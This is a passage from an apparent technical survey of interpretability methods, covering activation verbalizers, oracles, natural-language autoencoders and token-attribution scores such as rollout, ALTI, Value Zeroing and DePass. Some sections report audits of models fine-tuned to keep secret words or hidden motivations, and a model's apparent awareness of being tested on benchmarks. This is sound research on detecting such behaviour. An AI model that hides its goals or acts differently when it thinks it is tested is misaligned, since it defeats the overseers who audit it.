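| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.31 |

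On average, the trained verbalizer did no better than a model that saw only the text. With Ministral, the verbalizer scored 0.61, the text-only model scored 0.68, and Patchscopes scored 0.27.

The trained verbalizer beat the text-only model on both questions about athletes by statistically significant margins. The vectors may have contributed to this. But the text-only model tended to write long answers, which can hit the 20-token limit before giving the requested information, while the verbalizer had learned to answer briefly.

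Patchscopes had its own advantage because Li and colleagues inserted each vector into all 32 layers of the verbalizer in turn and counted the question as solved if any of the 32 outputs contained the answer. With one vector from layer 15 and a single insertion, Patchscopes scored at most 0.16 on any of the six question sets, and the text reconstructed from one vector did better on five of them. Patchscopes was also unstable. Its average rose from 0.38 to 0.49 when the researchers ran the same computations in a different order.

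### What the reconstructions show

Reconstructions from the vectors at all positions were almost perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences two texts share. From the last token's vector alone, the better of two reconstruction models scored 13. It reconstructed "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005." as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005."

These question sets can't distinguish a verbalizer that reconstructs the text internally before it answers from one that reports the examined model's own processing. This doesn't prove that verbalizers reconstruct the text, but it means a correct description may show only that the prompt was recoverable. The injectivity theorem guarantees that the prompt is recoverable in principle for decoder-only models, and the reconstructions show that a trained network can recover much of it in practice.

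Recovering the prompt from one token's vector is still useful evidence that the vector carries information about other tokens. The last token in the stadium example is only a full stop, so the year must have come from earlier tokens. But a researcher who wants to know what the model concluded from the text needs a test in which the text doesn't contain or imply the answer.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. When Li and colleagues added a statement to the New Zealand question that the currency "must be" the shekel, the trained verbalizer answered that it was. Rephrasing a question without changing its meaning lowered the trained verbalizer's score by about 4 points on average, and by much more for some questions.

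### When the two models know different facts

To find out whether a verbalizer uses its own knowledge or the examined model's, Li and colleagues taught the examined model facts that the verbalizer had never seen. They invented 72 people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. For each person, they fine-tuned the model on 250 biographies and 250 interviews. They then gave the model the sentence "My name is" followed by a person's name and asked the verbalizer about that person.

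The researchers prepared three versions of the data:

- In the original version, the facts fit common associations with the name. Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket.
- In the shuffled version, they redistributed the facts among the people, so that Aziz is from France and likes skiing.
- In the fantasy version, the names and the facts are both made up. Thexyx Wyryx is from Lumina and likes a dish called Braiseroast.

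With Llama, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the original version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the fantasy version, where both it and Patchscopes scored zero on all six attributes. The examined model itself had learned these facts fairly well, completing sentences about them with 50% to 92% accuracy, depending on the attribute.

In the shuffled version, the verbalizer wrongly gave the country from the original version in 94% of cases, although the examined model had not learned that country. The verbalizer had apparently recovered the name from the vectors and then guessed a likely country from the name alone.

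Patchscopes scored somewhat higher on two of the shuffled attributes, with 24% for sports and 27% for board games. But there are few common sports and board games, and Patchscopes had 32 attempts, so it could have guessed some answers correctly. A text-only model with 32 attempts scored 19% on both.

In a reverse test, Li and colleagues taught a verbalizer about a larger set of fantasy people and gave it vectors from an ordinary Llama model that had not been trained on them. The trained verbalizer scored between 12% and 45% on the six attributes, and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%, although a verbalizer that reported only the Llama model's knowledge should have failed. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so lucky guesses account for part of these scores, especially for Patchscopes.

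These results show that verbalizers fill gaps with their own knowledge. They are weaker evidence that verbalizers can't report the examined model's knowledge, because the facts may not have been in the vectors in a readable form. The model stores them in its parameters and is unlikely to retrieve someone's favourite food after reading "My name is Thexyx Wyryx". On the larger fantasy set, a linear probe found the right value only 18% to 38% of the time for people outside its training data. A verbalizer can also fail when the information is present. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) therefore distinguishes between a concept's presence in a vector and a verbalizer's ability to put it into words.

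### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded to an earlier version of this criticism in *Activation Oracles* with more varied training. They trained each oracle on about a million examples, which include LatentQA, yes-or-no questions about texts and a task called context prediction. In context prediction, the oracle receives the vectors of 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and must predict the tokens before or after them. This task directly rewards the oracle for recovering text, which makes text-only controls more necessary.

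Most of the main tests concern information that researchers added to a model by fine-tuning and that isn't in the prompt. The oracles had trained only on vectors from the original models. Karvonen and colleagues built their own shuffled set of 100 invented people because Li and colleagues' data weren't public. The oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, versus about 5% for an untrained verbalizer. An oracle for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Many of the values belonged to only three to five of the 100 people, so always naming the same value would usually be right 5% of the time or less. So the oracles seem to get some information from the vectors beyond the person's name, though not much in the open models.

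Another test applied the oracle to 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The word appeared in neither the fine-tuning data nor the prompts, so someone who saw only the prompt would have to guess. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested models that follow a hidden instruction, and report a score of 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. This is a weaker test, because the prompt contains the instruction in base64, a standard encoding of text as letters, digits and a few symbols. A language model that can decode base64 could find the instruction without any vectors.

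To control for the text more directly, the researchers ran an original model and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and gave the oracle only the difference between their vectors. Because the text is the same in both runs, it can't reveal what the fine-tuning changed. Each of the six fine-tuned models had learned to give bad medical advice, give risky financial advice or encourage risk-taking in extreme sports. With the oracle's descriptions, an automated auditor could typically identify the subject a model had been fine-tuned on. An earlier method did equally well but needed separate tuning for each task.

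Information that comes from the model can be obtained without reading its vectors. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, a method that only prompted the examined model did better than the oracle. Oracles also guess often, and their training doesn't teach them to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test of oracles for Qwen3 in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

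### Natural-language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a verbalizer without questions and answers about each vector. Their system consists of two adapted copies of the examined model. The verbalizer receives a single vector $h$ in place of a word's embedding and writes a description. The other copy, the reconstructor, reads only this description and produces a vector $\hat{h}$. Training brings $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

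$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average vector. A system that always produced the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Each description comes from one vector, so a correct statement about earlier words is more direct evidence of cross-token information than an answer based on vectors from all positions. But the method also favours descriptions of the text. Before the main training, both copies learn from summaries of the text up to the token in question. The reconstructor is made from the examined model's own layers, up to the one that $h$ came from, so it could probably compute something close to the original vector from a description that simply repeated the text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without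 Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues more generally that a description can contain enough information to identify a vector and still be wrong about what the vector does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often make false claims about the text, and that this didn't improve with training. One description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the prompt. Claims were more reliable when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, or when they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, training for reconstruction even made the descriptions less plausible, with the plausibility rate falling from 21% to 7.6%. An implausible description might claim that a baking recipe is about dogs. It is unclear whether plausibility also falls in larger models.

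On five tests with known answers, the descriptions became more informative during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes a text-only control. In one task, Qwen3-8B has to identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English, given either the essay or the descriptions. The researchers phrase the question in 32 ways, which makes it less likely that the text-only model fails just because of how one question is worded.

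### Descriptions that go beyond the text

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such conversations, each with a different language. The descriptions of the model's vectors referred to the language of the answer well before the model wrote anything in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. In one conversation, where the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers in the original language. Someone who saw only the text would have had little reason to expect the right language each time, although five conversations are a small sample.

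Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a larger test with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to have a hidden motivation. An automated auditor had to discover the motivation without access to the training data. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder's descriptions and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. The descriptions therefore contained useful information that the auditor rarely obtained by other means, though usually not enough to identify the motivation.

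The evidence is less clear when descriptions seem to reveal what a model believes. Descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A model given only the text might find the same difference, because benchmark problems have a recognizable format. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made test prompts more realistic, signs of test awareness became rarer. This also changed the text, so a model given only the text might have found the same decrease.

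The researchers also altered the model's internal vectors to strengthen or weaken its awareness of being tested, and the descriptions changed as expected. A model given only the text couldn't detect such a change. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a vector that encodes only how artificial the prompt seems would respond to all these manipulations in the same way as one that encodes awareness of being tested. The verbalizer may also have described only what the researchers added to the vectors.

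Editing a description and testing its effect on the model leaves a similar ambiguity. In one experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description at one token of the system prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's vector at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. They take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction that penalizes even numbers. The original description could also have come from the text alone, since the reward rule was in the prompt.

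## What do attribution scores measure when they divide a vector between its own token and the context?

Attribution methods follow the model's computation and divide a vector among the tokens that went into it. A probe or a verbalizer may recover "lawyer" from the vector at "questioned", but neither measures how much of the vector came from "lawyer". In the invented two-number example, "lawyer" received about a quarter of the updated vector when we counted the old vector at "questioned", and 78% when we left it out. Since 2020, researchers have proposed a series of methods for real models, most of which correct a fault in an earlier one.

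### Attention weights and rollout

The simplest score is the attention weight $a_{ij}$, usually averaged over a layer's heads. It ignores the token's old vector, which the residual connection adds back. It is also hard to interpret above the first layer. For example, a weight of 0.7 on the position of "lawyer" in layer 8 applies to a vector that already contains information from other words.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, dealt with both problems through a method called attention rollout. They average each layer's attention matrix $A_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on the diagonal and stands for the old vectors. They then multiply the results across layers:

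$$\hat{A}_\ell = 0.5A_\ell + 0.5I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}_1.$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the final vector at position $i$.

Take a model with two layers and attention in both directions, and an input of two tokens, "lawyers" and "disagreed". The top row of each matrix holds the weights for updating "lawyers", and the bottom row those for updating "disagreed":

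$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.6&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

Averaging with the identity matrix and multiplying gives

$$\hat{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.3&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat{A}_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0.25\\0.42&0.58\end{pmatrix}.$$

According to the bottom row, 42% of the final vector at "disagreed" comes from "lawyers". Of this, 24 percentage points (0.8 × 0.3) arrived in layer 1 and stayed, and 18 points (0.2 × 0.9) arrived in layer 2. The 58% from "disagreed" itself includes 2 points that moved to "lawyers" in layer 1 and came back in layer 2.

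Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that they had trained to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural. To get "blank-out" scores for comparison, they replaced each input word in turn with a token for an unknown word and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Across 2,000 sentences, the final layer's attention weights had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with the blank-out scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout. In the middle layers, the correlation for attention weights was close to zero.

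Rollout assumes that attention and the old vector have equal influence, and it treats a token's attention weight as a measure of how much that token contributes. It also fails in decoder-only models unless researchers correct for the causal mask. The first token in such a model can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches its position stays there. If the second token always divides its attention equally between the two positions, rollout keeps 75% of the second token's own share in each layer, which leaves about 0.01% after 32 layers. The first token gets the rest, whatever the two tokens actually contribute. Abnar and Zuidema expected a bias towards early tokens and recommended adjusting for the number of positions each token can attend to.

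### Different weights with the same output

Even within a single head, different attention weights can produce the same output when the text has more tokens than the head has dimensions, as *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proved.

Suppose that a text has $n$ tokens. Let $T$ be the matrix whose row $j$ is the value of token $j$ after the output matrix, $v_jW_O$. If $a$ is the row of attention weights for one position, the head's output there is $aT$. Each value has only $d_v$ numbers before the output matrix, so at most $d_v$ rows of $T$ are independent of one another. When $n$ is larger than $d_v$, there are at least $n-d_v$ independent directions $u$ for which $uT=0$. Adding such a $u$ to the weights leaves the output unchanged:

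$$(a+u)T = aT.$$

To be valid attention weights, the new weights must also sum to one and stay positive. They sum to one only if the entries of $u$ sum to zero. This condition removes at most one direction and leaves at least $n-d_v-1$. Softmax makes every weight in $a$ positive, so adding a small enough multiple of $u$ keeps them all positive.

Each attention head in BERT-base has 64 dimensions. For a text of 128 tokens, the attention weights could therefore change in at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent directions without affecting the head's output. In a minimal example with three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give an output of 2.

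Brunner and colleagues proposed "effective attention", which removes the part of the attention weights that does not affect the output. For texts of up to 64 tokens, it was the same as ordinary attention, but the two diverged as texts grew longer. BERT's middle layers give large attention weights to the separator, a special token placed after each passage, but these large weights disappeared in effective attention.

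Attention weights still have meaning despite the proof, because the model computes one particular set, and that set determines how the output would change if a value changed. If the middle value in the small example rises from 2 to 3, the output rises by 0.6 with the first set of weights and by 0.2 with the second. The proof only rules out inferring the weights from the output. The same problem affects other scores based on the separate terms of the sum, since 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 and 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 both equal 2.

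### The length of each contribution

An attention weight also ignores the size of the value that it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length of the whole term that a token adds to the head's output:

$$c_{ij} = \lVert a_{ij}\,v_jW_O \rVert.$$

A weight of 0.9 on a value of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of length 5 contributes 0.5.

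Earlier researchers found that BERT's separators receive large attention weights, but that changing these weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues explain this by showing that the separators' values are short, and tend to be shortest where the weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69). A head seems to attend to the separator when it has little to add. Common words also have shorter values than rare ones, although the weights show almost no relation to word frequency.

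In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues extended the method to the residual connection and to layer normalization, the rescaling of vectors that the simple outline of a layer left out. Write $x_i$ for the old vector and $y$ for the sum of $x_i$ and the attention output. Normalization subtracts the average of the entries of $y$ from each entry, divides by their standard deviation $s(y)$, multiplies each entry by a learned number in $\gamma$ and adds a constant. Apart from the constant, this splits exactly into one piece for each term $u$ in the sum:

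$$g(u) = \frac{u-\mathrm{mean}(u)}{s(y)}\odot\gamma.$$

The pieces add up because each is divided by the standard deviation of the whole sum, $s(y)$. The split therefore describes one computation exactly, but it doesn't predict how the result would change if a token were removed, because $s(y)$ would change too.

The researchers then compared the length of everything that came from other positions with the length of everything from the position itself, including the old vector:

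$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \text{pieces from other positions}\rVert}{\lVert \text{pieces from other positions}\rVert + \lVert \text{pieces from position } i\rVert}.$$

They calculated this context-mixing ratio for about 1,000 Wikipedia passages, along with similar ratios for earlier methods. These are the averages for a single layer:

| What the score counts | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
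| Lengths of weighted values | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights averaged with the identity matrix | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Lengths, with the old vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the old vector and normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout's equal split gives other positions more than twice the share calculated from vector lengths. The old vectors are much longer than what attention adds to them, and normalization reduces attention's share slightly further. For single tokens in BERT, the context's share ranges from 1.3% to 61.3%. In the middle and upper layers, it was larger at blanked-out words (19% to 30%) than overall (15% to 20%), as expected where BERT has to predict a missing word. Smaller models mixed in more context per layer, with 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in the largest.

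### Distance instead of length

A long piece may contribute little to the result, because it may point in a different direction from the sum or cancel against another piece. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) also point out that a few entries in a model's vectors are often extremely large. The usual formula for length squares each entry, so these few can dominate the score.

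Their method, ALTI, uses the same pieces but measures how close each one comes to the layer's output vector. It adds up the absolute differences between the entries, a distance written $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$. If $y_i$ is now the output vector and $T_{ij}$ the piece from position $j$, the share of $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i-T_{ij}\rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert y_i\rVert_1 - \lVert y_i-T_{ik}\rVert_1\right)}.$$

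In the invented example, the updated vector at "questioned" was (2.7, −0.8), with a length of 3.5 by this measure. The piece from "lawyer", (0.7, 0), is 2.8 away from that vector, and subtracting this distance from the length leaves 0.7. The piece from "questioned", (2, −0.8), is 0.7 away, which leaves 2.8. The shares are 20% for "lawyer" and 80% for "questioned". To cover several layers, ALTI multiplies the matrices of shares as rollout does, but without assuming an equal split.

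ALTI's formula can give strange results when large pieces cancel. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (−2, 0) and (0, 1), which sum to (1, 1). The first two pieces are further from the sum than the sum is from zero, so both score zero and the third token gets 100%. But without the first token, the vector would be (−2, 1), which points in a very different direction. ALTI measures how closely a piece resembles the result, which can differ greatly from how much the result would change if the piece were removed.

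### Removing one token's value

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, measure the effect of removing a token directly. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value of token $j$ to zero in all heads of one layer and runs the rest of that layer as usual. If $\tilde{x}_i$ is the layer's normal output at position $i$ and $\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j}$ is the output without the value of $j$, the score is the cosine distance between them:

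$$C_{ij} = 1-\cos\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\neg j},\,\tilde{x}_i\right).$$

Value Zeroing leaves the queries and keys unchanged, so every other token keeps its attention weight. Deleting the word from the input would change those weights, and the score would also reflect that change. Value Zeroing also covers the feed-forward step, which the other methods described so far leave out. But cosine distance depends only on direction, so a token that only lengthened the vector would score zero.

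For the invented example, which has no normalization or feed-forward step, the methods divide the same vector as follows. The Value Zeroing scores are scaled to add up to 100%.

| Method | "lawyer" | "questioned" | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Rollout over this one layer | 35% | 60% | 5% |
| Lengths of weighted values | 78% | 22% | 0% |
| Lengths, with the old vector | 25% | 75% | 0% |
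| ALTI | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Value Zeroing | 66% | 34% | 0% |

We know every number in the layer, so the scores differ only because the methods define a contribution differently. The largest differences come from the old vector at "questioned". Value Zeroing leaves that vector in place in both versions of the output, so the 34% that Value Zeroing gives "questioned" covers only what the word contributed through attention to itself.

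### Finding the cue word

Researchers have no independent record of how much each token contributes, so they test attribution methods on sentences where they know which word should matter. Mohebbi and colleagues used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with "do" blanked out. To choose "do" over "does", BERT has to use the cue word "pictures". They collected 4,276 such sentences from five sets, which cover agreement between subjects and verbs, between words like "these" and their nouns, and between pronouns like "themselves" and the words they refer to. They tested on half the sentences, where BERT chose the right form 96% of the time, and 99% after fine-tuning on the other half.

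One test measured how much of the score at the blanked-out position went to the cue word in each layer. Attention weights did worse than random scores. The lengths of the weighted values did much better, but adding the residual connection and normalization made it look as if BERT hardly used the cue. ALTI's scores for single layers were also poor. Gradient-based scores, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each vector, highlighted the cue only in the early layers. Value Zeroing gave the cue more weight than the other context-mixing methods did in every layer.

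This is good evidence against plain attention weights, but it is less useful for choosing between the other methods. A method that assigns 80% of a vector to its own position can assign the cue at most 20%, however well it ranks the remaining words. The researchers also used a measure based only on ranking, which reduces this disadvantage. BERT must get the grammatical number of "pictures" from somewhere, but it doesn't have to get it directly from that position in every layer. Information about the cue could reach "of" first and move on from there, in which case a correct score for the later layer would favour "of".

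Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the methods with blank-out, using rollout to combine scores across layers. Value Zeroing had the highest rank correlations, but they were modest, at 0.26 in the original BERT and 0.31 in the fine-tuned one.

| Method, combined across layers | Original BERT | Fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Lengths of weighted values | 0.19 | 0.14 |
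| Lengths, with the old vector and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.71 that Abnar and Zuidema found for rollout in their small model didn't carry over to BERT. Low correlations don't necessarily mean the scores are wrong, though. Blanking out a word changes the attention weights in every layer, which Value Zeroing is designed to prevent. Blank-out also measures only the choice between two candidate words, such as "do" and "does" or "these" and "this", while Value Zeroing counts every change in a vector, including changes unrelated to grammatical number.

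### A test on speech

French homophones allow a test in which the probed word can't supply the answer by itself. In "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), "livres" sounds like the singular "livre", so a model that transcribes the sentence has to get the plural from "les". In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) collected 1,000 recordings of this kind that all five of their models transcribed correctly at the relevant words.

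Two of the models have only an encoder, a transformer that processes the sound with attention in both directions. In one of them, XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the ambiguous word in the middle layers, especially layers 10, 12 and 15. Value Zeroing and the lengths of weighted values gave largely similar results, while attention weights were nearly uniform. In a version of the model with random parameters, the cue's contribution was low in every layer.

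The other three models belong to the Whisper family, in which an encoder processes the sound and a decoder then writes the text one token at a time. The scores were low in most of the encoder, but high in the decoder between the written cue and the word that follows it. Whisper therefore seemed to get the plural more from the "les" it had just written than from the sound of "les".

The researchers checked this by removing the cue. When they silenced it in the recording, the encoder-only models became much less confident in the correct word, while Whisper's confidence hardly changed. Whisper's confidence fell sharply when they replaced the written cue with an unknown token. So the attribution scores had correctly indicated which copy of the cue each model depended on. This is stronger evidence for the scores than the modest correlations in BERT, although the task was easier because each ambiguous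 word had only one cue.

### How much of a vector is its own

Kobayashi and colleagues concluded from their low mixing ratios that BERT's layers mostly preserve the vectors they receive. This could explain why other researchers could replace many of BERT's attention patterns with uniform ones with little loss in performance. If attention adds only a fifth of each vector, changing its pattern should often have little effect.

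Mohebbi and colleagues object that the ratio treats the old vector as the token's own contribution. This is correct in the first layer, where the old vector at "questioned" contains only the word and its position. By layer 8, the old vector also contains whatever seven rounds of attention have added, so preserving it preserves context too. They leave the residual connection unchanged and score only what passes through attention in the current layer.

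The objection matters because the final vector can consist mostly of context even if each layer preserves most of what it receives. Suppose that each of BERT's 12 layers takes 18.8% of a vector from other positions and keeps 81.2%. If no material returns to the position it came from, only $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%, of the final vector has been there since the input. This figure is only an illustration, because vector lengths don't combine this neatly and the feed-forward steps also change the vectors. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to trace vectors back to the input and also found strong mixing, though a vector's own token usually remained its largest single contributor.

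Both sides are right about what they measure. The ratio measures how much one layer changes a vector by mixing in other positions, and the objection doesn't affect that result. But the ratio can divide a vector between its token and the context only in the first layer, and Value Zeroing can't do so in any layer because it doesn't score the old vector. Such a division requires following each input token through all the layers.

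### Following each token through the model

Rollout and ALTI try to divide a vector among the input tokens by multiplying shares across layers, which discards the vectors and keeps only their sizes. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the vectors. It splits the vector at every position into one piece per input token and passes the pieces through a decoder-only model separately.

Write $x_i^{(m)}$ for the piece of the vector at position $i$ that comes from input token $m$. At the input, the piece for $m=i$ is the token's own embedding and all other pieces are zero. Attention then moves the pieces with the weights from the model's normal run:

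$$x_i^{(m)} \leftarrow x_i^{(m)} + \sum_h\sum_j a_{ij}^h\,\tilde{x}_j^{(m)}W_V^hW_O^h,$$

where $h$ numbers the heads, $W_V^h$ is the matrix that computes values, and the tilde stands for normalization. If "questioned" attends to "lawyer", it receives both the piece that "lawyer" contributed there and the piece that "lawyer" had already received from "The".

The feed-forward step is harder to split because it isn't linear. It consists of many units, or neurons, and each neuron $k$ adds a fixed vector $b_k$ in proportion to its activation $z_{ik}$. Hong and colleagues keep the activations from the normal run and divide each neuron's output among the pieces:

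$$x_i^{(m)} \leftarrow x_i^{(m)} + \sum_k \alpha_{imk}\,z_{ik}\,b_k, \qquad \alpha_{imk}=\frac{\exp\left(f_k\cdot x_i^{(m)}\right)}{\sum_{m'}\exp\left(f_k\cdot x_i^{(m')}\right)}.$$

$f_k$ contains the weights the neuron applies to the vector. The fractions $\alpha$ add up to one, so the pieces add up exactly to the model's vector.

Any fractions that add up to one would preserve the total, so an exact total doesn't mean that the division is the only correct one. Hong and colleagues call their rule heuristic and compared it with two others on factual prompts, using Llama-2-7b-chat. Removing the 10% of tokens with the highest scores changed the probability of the correct answer by 81% on average with their rule and by 65% and 59% with the alternatives. Their rule therefore found influential tokens better, but the choice of rule affects the scores. Their rule also gives a share of a neuron's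 output to pieces that add nothing to its input, because exp(0) is 1. If one token adds 2 to the input and 100 others add nothing, the first token gets only about 7% of the output.

Keeping the attention weights fixed also leaves out a word's influence on where other positions attend. In the study of copied names, the context words helped the final position find "Orwell", although their vectors generally didn't contain the name. DePass would count what the final position received from each word, but not this influence. Value Zeroing has the same limitation within a layer.

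Because the pieces are vectors, researchers can also ask which token supplied a particular property. If a linear probe reads a property along a direction $w$, its score at position $i$ splits into one number per input token:

$$w\cdot x_i = \sum_m w\cdot x_i^{(m)}.$$

The other methods above give each token only one overall share.

Hong and colleagues applied this method to a direction in the vectors of Llama-3.1-8B that responds to texts about climate change. In a sentence with the phrase "climate change", the vector at "change" had a value of 15.7 along this direction. "Climate" contributed 16.5 and "change" itself only 0.6, while some other words made negative contributions. At "environmental", later in the sentence, the value was 7.5. "Climate" contributed 9.4, and the contribution of "environmental" itself was slightly negative. A researcher who looked only at the vector at "environmental"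 might have concluded that the word itself produced the response.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether this distinction has practical value. They put a false statement before a factual question and trained probes to detect untruthful content. An existing method, TACS, removes the tokens at which the probes detect such content. Hong and colleagues instead removed the same number of tokens, choosing those that had contributed most to the detections. With the false statement in place, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 10% of the questions correctly. TACS raised this to 26%, and removing the contributing tokens raised it to 43%. The new method beat TACS on all six models in this test. In a multiple-choice test, it did better on the four Llama models but worse on the two Qwen2 models. Evidently, a probe can detect a property at one token when a different token supplied it.

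### Attribution to a vector and to an output

A token's contribution to an output can differ from its contribution to the last vector, because the output depends on only some of what that vector contains. After "The capital of France is", a model might continue with "Paris" or with "known", as in "known for its museums". The model computes both probabilities from the same vector, but a token that contributed to that vector can contribute more to one probability than to the other.

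DePass can give a token different scores for different candidate output words. It takes the dot product of the token's piece of the vector and the vector that the model uses to score the candidate. Hong and colleagues report scores of 8.9 for "capital" and 5.1 for "France" when the candidate is "Paris", but 6.0 and 1.8 when it is "known". Rollout cannot take the candidate into account. For both candidates, it gave 35% to the marker at the start of the text and 13% to every other token. The marker's larger share also looks like the bias towards the first position.

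Researchers had adapted attention-based scores to particular outputs before. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combined relevance scores with gradients across the layers, so that each class a model can choose gets its own map of important inputs. A recent method for decoder-only models is HETA, which Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) present in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. It calculates the score of token $i$ for a predicted token at position $P$ as

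$$\mathrm{Attr}(i\to P)=M_i\left(\beta S_i+\gamma D_i\right).$$

- $M_i$ combines a version of rollout that follows only routes ending at the prediction with the lengths of the values. These factors add up to one over all tokens.
- $S_i$ measures sensitivity through the second derivatives of the predicted token's log-probability (the Hessian). Ordinary gradients can be close to zero even though a larger change to the token would have an effect.
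- $D_i$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token masked.
- $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weight of $S_i$ and $D_i$.

Only $M_i$ resembles the methods that divide a vector, while the other two terms measure effects on the prediction. Because HETA multiplies by $M_i$, a token with a very small $M_i$ scores low even if masking it changes the prediction greatly. The scores are never negative, so they don't show whether a token made the predicted word more or less likely. HETA also doesn't divide vectors in the middle of the model, so a high score for "lawyer" in predicting the word after "questioned" wouldn't show that the vector at "questioned" in layer 10 comes largely from "lawyer".

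Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on 2,000 texts that each joined part of a story to a science passage and a question about the science. They measured the total score on the relevant words of the science passage minus the total on the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four models, and rollout between −0.52 and −0.39. However, they say that the scores for each text add up to one, which would make a result above 1 impossible. The reported numbers must be on some other scale, so they don't show how much better HETA is at finding the relevant words.

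## Why can a probe and an attribution score disagree about the same vector?

Brunner and colleagues applied both kinds of measurement to BERT. With a simple linear map, they could identify the token at a position from its last-layer vector 93% of the time, but by their gradient-based attribution score, that token's median share of the vector was only 10.7%. These results are compatible, though they may seem contradictory, because the linear map tests whether the token can be identified from the vector, while the attribution score estimates how much of the vector comes from that token.

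### Finding the token and measuring its share

For each layer, Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map to recover the input vector at a position from the contextual vector there. BERT's input vector encodes the token, its position and which passage it belongs to. They compared the map's output with the input vectors of all the tokens in the same text and chose the one at the smallest angle. The texts were 408 pairs of sentences from a collection of paraphrases, with 21,723 tokens in total, and they tested the map only on texts it had not trained on. The average text had 58 tokens, so a random choice would be right 1.7% of the time.

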